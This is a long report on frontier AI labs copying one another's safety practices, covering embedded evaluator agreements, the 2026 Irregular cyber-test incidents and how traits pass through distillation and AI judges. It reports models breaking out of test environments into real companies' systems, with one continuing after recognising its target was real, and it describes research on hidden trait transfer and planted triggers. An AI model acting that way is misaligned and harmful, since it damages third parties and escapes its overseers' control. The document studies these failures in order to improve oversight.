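OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate the break-in. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

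### From a phrase to an agreement

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan for slowing AI development. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic didn't announce its terms until a month later, so Altman had few specifics to match when he made his promise.

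Evaluators soon tried to define the phrase. On 18 September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier developers. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they assess. They also wanted each company to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

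Four days later OpenAI published its own list of seven principles and four areas for assessors to examine (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can do that job without working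 inside the company, so a company could probably honour the accord without embedding anyone.

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been negotiating for significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in them, according to CNA, a Singapore broadcaster that carries Reuters' reports. Some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid, because the details a company considers valuable may also be the ones readers need to judge the risk.

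On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes another METR proposal from the same month, in which METR said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

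Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared it to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic chose its own inspector, which banks don't do.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside those models).

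### The terms side by side

The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements to Anthropic's arrangement with METR, as CNA and UA.News describe it. The terms of the OpenAI agreements come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), other Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

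| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training |
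| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected tests and records |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
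| Publication | METR, without prior approval | Apollo, in two reports, with limits on what employees tell it | Transluce, but nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redactions | A few narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

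METR's work at OpenAI is the most direct comparison, because the evaluator is the same. METR can examine risks and practices across Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI it will first look for misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest use of reinforcement learning so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run and study versions of the model saved along the way. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

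Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to find and fix problems during training, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is the weakest of the four as an independent check.

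The table makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because METR is the only evaluator it has given this much access. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle level will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval. So despite their restrictions, Apollo and Transluce have better publication rights at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic.

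### How much power OpenAI has over the findings

Press accounts of OpenAI's scheme differ. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Boise State Public Radio quoted OpenAI's Lama Ahmad as saying the company is giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

According to the evaluators' own terms, OpenAI can't remove a conclusion from Apollo's report just because it is unfavourable, and Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI has much more power over the evidence. It decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of anything that isn't public, which includes most of what an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the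 Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its testers, the board committee would hear about it but the public wouldn't. Yet Apollo's main argument for embedding was that outsiders need to see what happens before release.

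Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it finds nothing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also makes interviews much less useful as evidence of anything OpenAI doesn't want to confirm.

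Mother Jones is therefore right about access, but it is wrong if "final say" means the power to dictate conclusions. Anthropic has less power than OpenAI over both access and conclusions, at least with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as the areas for redaction. Redacting architectural details could still matter, since a model's design may affect how easily anyone can monitor its reasoning.

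### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but he argues that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI tied the scheme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's 12 September promise, and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to a weaker commitment.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. She said employees can show evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

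OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI calls the scheme a first phase. Transluce's agreement offers some support for this, since it includes a plan for a more complete assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper embedded access", but OpenAI and Transluce haven't settled the details.

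Mowshowitz is right about the first phase, because approved contacts and a handful of models amount to much less access than an employee has. OpenAI had some reason to start small, since each additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak its secrets. But Anthropic had the same reason and still gave six people broad access a month earlier. If Transluce's 2027 agreement still bars it from publishing on internal models, it will be hard to keep describing the restrictions as early problems in a pilot.

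Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that neither Anthropic nor the other company has fully kept its promise of employee-like access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide and finds the arrangement expensive and annoying.

OpenAI's pledge is one of the clearest cases of following in this field, since Altman made it in direct response to Anthropic's. The November agreements have more possible causes. OpenAI had to honour the accord and answer for the Hugging Face break-in. California had also just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements must have taken weeks to negotiate, so the lawsuit came too late to explain them, but it gave OpenAI another reason to publicise them.

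A follower can match a pledge by name and weaken its terms because it gets credit for the pledge before it takes on the burden. Newspapers report the pledge the day it is announced, and job candidates remember it. The burden comes weeks later, in an agreement that few people read. The phrase "employee-like access" also doesn't specify which employee, and an intern and a head of security see very different things. A count of developers with embedded evaluators would treat Anthropic and OpenAI the same, much as METR's index of safety frameworks counts vague and precise ones alike.

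Standard disclosure would make this harder. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If every evaluator disclosed these details in the same format, readers could quickly see how far a follower had departed from the leader's terms.

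### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord. When the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed companies' calls for embedded evaluators, it cited public statements by five executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which isn't one of the accord's six companies. None of the five executives is from Meta.

It is less clear what the three companies have done to put the idea into practice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. A company that joins late can now choose which version to copy. An arrangement like Anthropic's with METR would require it to give up more control, but one like Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would also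 let it claim to have an embedded evaluator.

### When developers share an evaluator

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods affects both companies. In May it had already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI that automates research (METR, 2026). METR also helped invent the safety framework, advised G42 on its framework, and keeps the index of which companies have one.

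Suppose Alder and Birch have the same hidden flaw, and any evaluator has a 20 percent chance of using a method that can't detect it. If the companies share an evaluator, it will either catch the flaw at both or miss it at both, so the chance of a double miss is 20 percent. If they hire different evaluators who err independently, that chance falls to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), but the chance that at least one company's flaw goes unnoticed rises from 20 to 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The evaluators miss the same number of flaws on average either way.

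Separate evaluators therefore help most when they can share what they find. In 96 percent of cases at least one of the two finds the flaw and could warn the other company. If confidentiality agreements prevent that warning, much of the benefit disappears. In practice, two evaluators' mistakes also wouldn't be fully independent, since they read the same research and may use the same AI agents to search records.

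Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. If METR measured how much AI speeds up OpenAI's progress, as it has done for Anthropic, outsiders could compare the two companies, which they can't do when two evaluators define progress differently. METR can also check one company for a problem it first saw at the other, as long as it doesn't reveal secrets. Because it has seen what Anthropic allows, it can more credibly tell OpenAI that wider access is workable. An evaluator that assesses only one developer has less bargaining power, since it would lose all its access if that developer shut it out.

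The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal would keep some of both benefits. A company would embed several organisations, which could include an evaluator that also works for its rivals, and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI is closer to this than Anthropic, because METR, Apollo and Transluce will all look for misaligned behaviour there in different ways. If METR overlooks something in the big training run, Apollo might find it. At Anthropic, METR is so far the only outside evaluator with enough access to find such problems.

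## Test failures at developers that used the same contractor

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all hired Irregular, an Israeli security company, to test how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from all four companies got into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular's mistake affected all four because they used the same supplier, not because they had copied each other's documents.

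### What went wrong in Irregular's tests

Irregular gave the models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) names Irregular's test environment in all three incidents Anthropic had found. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither noticed.

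In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The other two incidents happened in different exercises and affected different organisations.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test for the same reason. A day later Meta disclosed that its model, told to attack an invented company, had broken into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 September Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. One of the companies had the same name as the invented target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity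 firm*.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all its customers' disclosures to "the same underlying issue" in a single exercise, and says that different models targeted the same real website. This matches what OpenAI, Meta and Google described, but Anthropic reported three different exercises. Most likely, the open internet connection affected several exercises, and the unlucky name made one of them much more dangerous. The same fault recurred at all four developers, though Irregular's account slightly oversimplifies it.

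Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Much of that time pressure probably comes from its customers' release schedules. If so, the developers helped create the conditions for the mistake.

### Failures without Irregular

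Irregular was not involved in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that it happened during the company's own internal tests, where the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had isolated its models and they got past the controls, whereas Irregular had never set up the isolation properly. Some early news reports comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Meta mentioned only the Hugging Face case for OpenAI, which made it look as though the contractor's mistake had not affected OpenAI.

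The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had a test failure. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could look for tools as a real attacker would. It told them which systems they could attack and named several that were off limits, but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in an AISI test.

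At least seven pairings of a developer and a test environment are known to have failed: four at Irregular, two at AISI and one inside OpenAI. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident of its own, but ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions it without naming a contractor.

Irregular's mistake explains why four developers had nearly the same accident, but not why models keep escaping test environments. Without Irregular, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had incidents that July, although Meta and Google might have had none.

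The count probably also exaggerates the contractor's share of the problem. When Anthropic found its incidents, Irregular could search its records and warn its other customers. If four developers each had a different fault in their own test environments, each would have to find it alone, and some of those faults might still be undiscovered.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI also all ran these tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do without them. This is a sensible method, but it makes isolating the tests much more important. A developer that copies the method without equally good isolation and monitoring risks similar failures, whichever contractor it hires.

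### How much depended on the models

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that people misread the incidents as four developers separately losing control of their models, which would mean that the models had become dangerously capable. Constantin instead attributes the incidents to one badly configured test environment and considers them mainly a problem of managing suppliers. On this view, a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is only doing the exercise it was set.

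That fairly describes how most of the runs began, but it is less accurate about how some ended. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this didn't make it stop. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Google reported that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, but outsiders can't check this.

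Irregular thinks the episode shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real website had weak security and most frontier models could have broken in. But that argument covers only the models' ability to break in, and they behaved quite differently after recognising that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but it conceded in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The later view is more credible, partly because it reflects worse on Anthropic. Irregular's mistake gave all four companies' models the same opportunity, but each company's own training affected how far its models went.

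### How long the warning took

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar, and it had found all three incidents by the end of the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular says it informed all the affected developers by the end of the month.

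Once somebody had looked, the warning took two days to get from Anthropic to OpenAI through their shared contractor. The harm came from the three months it took to find the fault. Google's test took place in May, so if Anthropic or Irregular had caught the April incident within a week or two, Irregular could have closed the connection before Gemini used it. Lahav told Bloomberg that the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, which makes the delay look worse.

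The incidents were hard to spot because they were rare and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, most of it legitimate. Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each run independently had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one in 5,000 runs would be 39 percent (1 − 0.9999^5000).

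AISI did much better. Its test began on 25 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Because AISI had intentionally connected its models to the internet, it may have had more reason to watch what they did there.

Google publicly confirmed the incidents 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure. Google said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, ETV Bharat reports. The delay probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, who already knew, but developers that used other contractors would have learned more from an earlier account. Irregular also held back its own findings until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, so the last customer to comment determined when everyone else could read them.

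### How a shared cause changes the odds

Engineers can estimate the chance of a common-cause failure with the beta-factor model. For two developers, the formula is

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one developer's testing fails in a given year, and β (beta) is the share of that chance that comes from a cause the two developers have in common, such as a mistake by their contractor. The first term, βp, is the chance that the shared cause makes both fail. The remaining chance, (1 − β)p, comes from each developer's own mistakes. The formula squares it because both developers would have to make such a mistake separately.

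Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5 percent and β is 20 percent. The chance that the shared cause makes both developers fail is then 1 percent (0.2 × 0.05). Each developer also has a 4 percent chance of failing for its own reasons, so the chance that both do is 0.16 percent (0.04 × 0.04). The total chance of a double failure is 1.16 percent. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05). Sharing a fifth of the risk therefore makes a double failure more than four times as likely, although each developer's total risk is still 5 percent.

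The effect grows quickly with the number of developers. If four share the contractor and its mistakes always affect all four, the chance that all four fail is still about 1 percent. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, it would be 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. When four customers of the same company report similar accidents within a few months, a shared cause is the natural first guess. Irregular confirmed that there was one in this case.

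Nobody can calculate the real β from the 2026 incidents, because the developers haven't published how many of their tests went well or how many faults they found in their own environments. β would also vary by type of fault. It would be close to 100 percent for a mistake in an exercise that Irregular gives to every customer, but might be close to zero for a fault in a developer's own software.

### What the companies changed

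The table lists what each company did about the Irregular incidents.

| Company | First response | Later changes and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stopped all cyber tests on 23 July | New rules for outside testers; stronger containment and monitoring; 150 product engineers moved mainly to security work |
| OpenAI | Disclosed the incident on 4 August | A review of how it identifies risky outside tests, approves internet access and raises the alarm |
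| Meta | Began an investigation | A promised "full retrospective" |
| Google | Made sure the three affected companies knew | Worked with Irregular on changes to its testing |
| Irregular | Switched off the exercise and searched its logs | More manual review; a team to challenge its assumptions about containment; fresh checks of invented names before each run |

Anthropic made the most specific changes. Reuters reported on 31 August that the company had resumed outside cyber tests after a pause of several weeks, separate from its pause in some training. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the new rules and the transfer of engineers. Anthropic's pre-release checks now also include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve without leaving the permitted area. This lets Anthropic find out whether a model will leave that area before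 a contractor's mistake gives the model a real target.

Meta has disclosed the least. It promised a retrospective "once we have all the facts", according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, but had apparently not published it by early December. OpenAI's planned review covers the right questions, but other developers can't tell from a plan which answers to copy.

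### Whether a specialist is worth the shared exposure

Developers have good reasons to use a company like Irregular. Anthropic values outside partners because their assessments are independent and their tests are more varied than those it could build alone. Irregular has about 50 employees, and Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reports that its test environment saves the large developers from needing hundreds of security staff for manual testing.

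Hiring a specialist can be worthwhile even if it makes simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers running their own tests would each have an independent 10 percent chance of a failure. Both would fail 1 percent of the time. If they hire the same specialist, who halves each developer's risk to 5 percent, and β is 20 percent, both fail 1.16 percent of the time, but the expected number of failures falls by half.

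That is probably a good trade for accidents like those of 2026, because one break-in at each of two developers does about as much damage to outside companies in the same month as in different years. The trade is worse when the fault makes every model look harmless, because all the contractor's customers could then release dangerous models at once.

Irregular's customers apparently still considered it worth using. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it had lost no clients and its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also confirmed in August that they were still working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

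The developers may not have had many alternatives. The same article cites a CNBC report that only a few organisations can run advanced cyber tests on AI models. It names the others besides Irregular as Apollo Research and METR, which already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that left Irregular would probably still share a tester with its rivals.

Developers that share a contractor can still check its work separately. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. In the example with a 5 percent risk and a β of 20 percent, if each developer independently catches half of all faults before they do harm, the chance that both fail drops from 1.16 to 0.29 percent. That is close to the figure for fully independent failures without checks.

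Contracts could help too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that customers should be able to ask, months later, whether their tests ran on a configuration that turned out to be faulty. To answer, the contractor would have to record each test's exact set-up. With these records, Irregular could have told customers which of their runs had an open connection, and Google wouldn't have had to depend on Anthropic searching its own files first.

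## Safety training copied through another lab's models, data and written principles

Irregular could fix its test environment in less than a day, but a fault that enters a model during training is harder to find and remove. A developer can pick up such a fault from a frontier lab by training its model on the lab's written principles, training it on answers from the lab's model, or letting the lab's model judge which answers are good.

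### Using a leader's written principles

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. The licence for *Claude's constitution* (2026) lets anyone use the text for any purpose without asking permission. OpenAI uses the same licence for its counterpart, the Model Spec, according to Techzine.

Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and on material that Claude produces from it. Claude simulates conversations to which the constitution's guidelines apply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank possible answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

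Suppose Birch copies both the text and the method. It replaces Claude's name with its own model's and adds the document to its training data. Its model then writes practice conversations, drafts several answers to each, and ranks them by how well they fit the principles. Birch trains the model to give the highest-ranked answers.

Birch's model gets Anthropic's values from the text, which includes absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. But how a general principle is interpreted in a particular conversation depends on Birch's own model, so two companies with the same text can end up with models that behave differently. Birch also chooses the topics of the practice conversations, and its model will get little practice on topics Birch leaves out.

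Birch can read every sentence before it adopts the document and cross out what it doesn't want. The main danger is adopting a sensible principle that doesn't suit Birch's customers. For example, the text might advise caution about drug overdoses because the model could be talking to anyone, but a nurse on a hospital ward may need to know at once which dose is dangerous. Anthropic notes that it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

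Copying the constitution also doesn't reproduce Claude. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude may not always live up to it. Birch's model could depart from it further, because Birch doesn't have the rest of Anthropic's training. Birch's copy is also fixed, so it will fall out of date if Anthropic revises the text, as it expects to.

### Training on a leader's answers

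Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

To distil Alder's model, Birch would collect a set of questions, send them to the model, discard the bad answers and train its own model to reproduce the rest. Birch's model would pick up Alder's values along with the answers. Suppose many of the questions are about problems at work, and Alder's model nearly always advises people to speak to a colleague before reporting a problem. Birch's model will learn to give the same advice, although nobody at Birch discussed whether it was right.

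Birch makes value choices too when it selects the questions and decides which answers are bad. If it asks only about programming, its training data will contain few refusals and its model will learn little about when to refuse. Birch also won't get anything Alder runs outside the model, such as a separate filter for requests about biological weapons.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Birch could read every answer before training on it and still not know everything its model would learn. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the preference and trained a student model on the rest. The student, which began as a copy of the same model, developed the preference too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues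 note that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

The change can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept only correctly formatted numbers in the training data. They asked Qwen 50 questions a hundred times each. It mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4 percent, depending on the training settings, after training on 10,000 examples from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

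A misaligned teacher model can pass on harmful traits to the students trained on its data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil, trained students only on numbers it generated, and asked each student 300 open questions. Students of an ordinary teacher gave unsafe answers 2.0 percent of the time. Students of the evil teacher did so 10.7 percent of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7 percent after 40,000. One student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed surveillance and control of resources. A small trial run could therefore look fairly safe even if training on the full dataset would produce an unsafe model.

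Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher more likely to name that animal and slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns the same shift, and so acquires the preference. In a model with a different internal organisation, a shift that helped to predict the numbers would be unrelated to the animal.

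### What a different base model changes

This explanation fits a limit on the original result. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on as long as the teacher and student shared a base model, the model a developer starts from before further training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so most followers can't build on the same base as Claude or GPT. If the limit always held, these followers would face little risk from hidden traits. The risk would be greatest for a small company that builds on an openly available model and takes its training data from another version of that model.

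Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how firm the limit is, and even on when the effect occurs within one model. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the model, not when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the student with background instructions that differed from those used in training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect with all the weights trained, though mainly in very small models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

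*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within one. Dong and colleagues still found some between different models. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, Claude or another well-known model, removed all the names from its output, and used that output to train Gemma, a Google model. With enough examples, Gemma ranked the teacher's false identity first. The researchers warn against treating a different base model as "a reliable safeguard".

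The most important result for followers comes from ordinary training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen teacher, one to accept risks to people to reach its goals and the other to avoid such risks. Both teachers answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained students with other base models on these answers and tested the students in the role of managers choosing between a business goal and people's safety.

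Granite, an IBM model, avoided harm in 52 percent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28 percent after learning from the reckless one. Much of the difference came from about 2 percent of the words and word fragments in the answers, where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen left these out of the training, the gap fell from 23 to 10 percentage points. Further safety training in which the students imitated safe answers made them avoid harm less often. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more careful, but the reckless teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's students given the same training.

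But Granite barely changed when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a teacher from the French company Mistral AI. They also gave their teachers opposite dispositions, and two real companies' models would probably differ less. Still, a follower can't assume that its own base model protects it, even when every answer it trains on is correct.

Filtering out bad behaviour doesn't fully prevent its transfer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models picked up unsafe habits from their teachers even though researchers had removed the unsafe examples from the training data. The remaining actions were, if anything, less consequential than an ordinary model's, so a student that only imitated them should have become more cautious.

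### Faults may pass on more easily than refusals

In these experiments, a follower that tested its model by counting refusals of harmful requests would have missed most of what the model had inherited. Dong and colleagues' evil teacher made its students give worse advice but hardly changed how likely they were to begin their response to a harmful request with a refusal. Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on refusals.

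*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested refusals more directly. Researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a teacher model refuse. A student model picked up this behaviour only weakly from the teacher's text, but much better when it could also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. A developer that copies another lab's model through a commercial service normally can't see all these probabilities, so it would probably inherit fewer refusals than a company that distils its own model.

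A copied model can also lack fixes made to the original. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined eight ways of stopping a model from relying on misleading patterns in its data. Ordinary distillation didn't reliably preserve these fixes, and many student models relied on the misleading patterns more than their teachers did. So Birch could copy some of Alder's faults and miss Alder's fixes for others.

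### Letting a leader's model be the judge

A follower can also use the leader's model to rate answers during reinforcement learning, without training on any text that model wrote. This is faster and cheaper than using human raters.

In a common version of the method, Birch's model writes several answers to the same question and Alder's model scores each one. The training program then makes Birch's model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to give those that scored below it.

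Suppose Birch's model writes four answers to a question about sharpening knives. Under Birch's instructions to the judge, the two helpful answers deserve 7 points and the two refusals deserve 6. The helpful answers are above the average of 6.5, so the model learns to help. But the judge is Alder's model, which tends to add two points for caution. That raises the refusals to 8 and the average to 7.5, so Birch's model learns to refuse, although Birch has no rule about knives. If the judge added two points to every answer, the model would still learn to help, because the average would also rise by two.

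Birch makes a value choice when it writes the scoring instructions, and Alder's model, as the judge, determines whatever they leave open. An instruction like "Prefer safe answers" leaves much more to the model than a page of worked examples would.

A student can learn a visible habit like this from any judge, because it is trained on which of its answers score well. Hidden preferences seem to transfer less easily. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a favourite animal scored the lists. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved towards that animal. The shifts were small and seldom changed which animal the student named. When the judge came from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting.

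In some settings, judges that favored rude or harsh answers passed this tendency on to the student's answers. These judges used the same base model as the student, so the result is a warning mainly for developers whose models judge themselves.

Tang and Yen did find transfer between model families from scores alone. Granite avoided harm in 43 percent of cases when the cautious teacher had scored its answers and in 33 percent when the reckless one had. The results probably differ because Tang and Yen's teachers scored ordinary answers word by word, whereas Kim and Choi's judges gave one score to a whole list of nonsense. A developer that asks a commercial model for one verdict per answer gets as little detail as Kim and Choi's students did, but the answers being scored are meaningful text.

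### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can only correct mistakes that it doesn't make itself. To find out how often models share mistakes, researchers have to allow for chance, since two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The standard correction is

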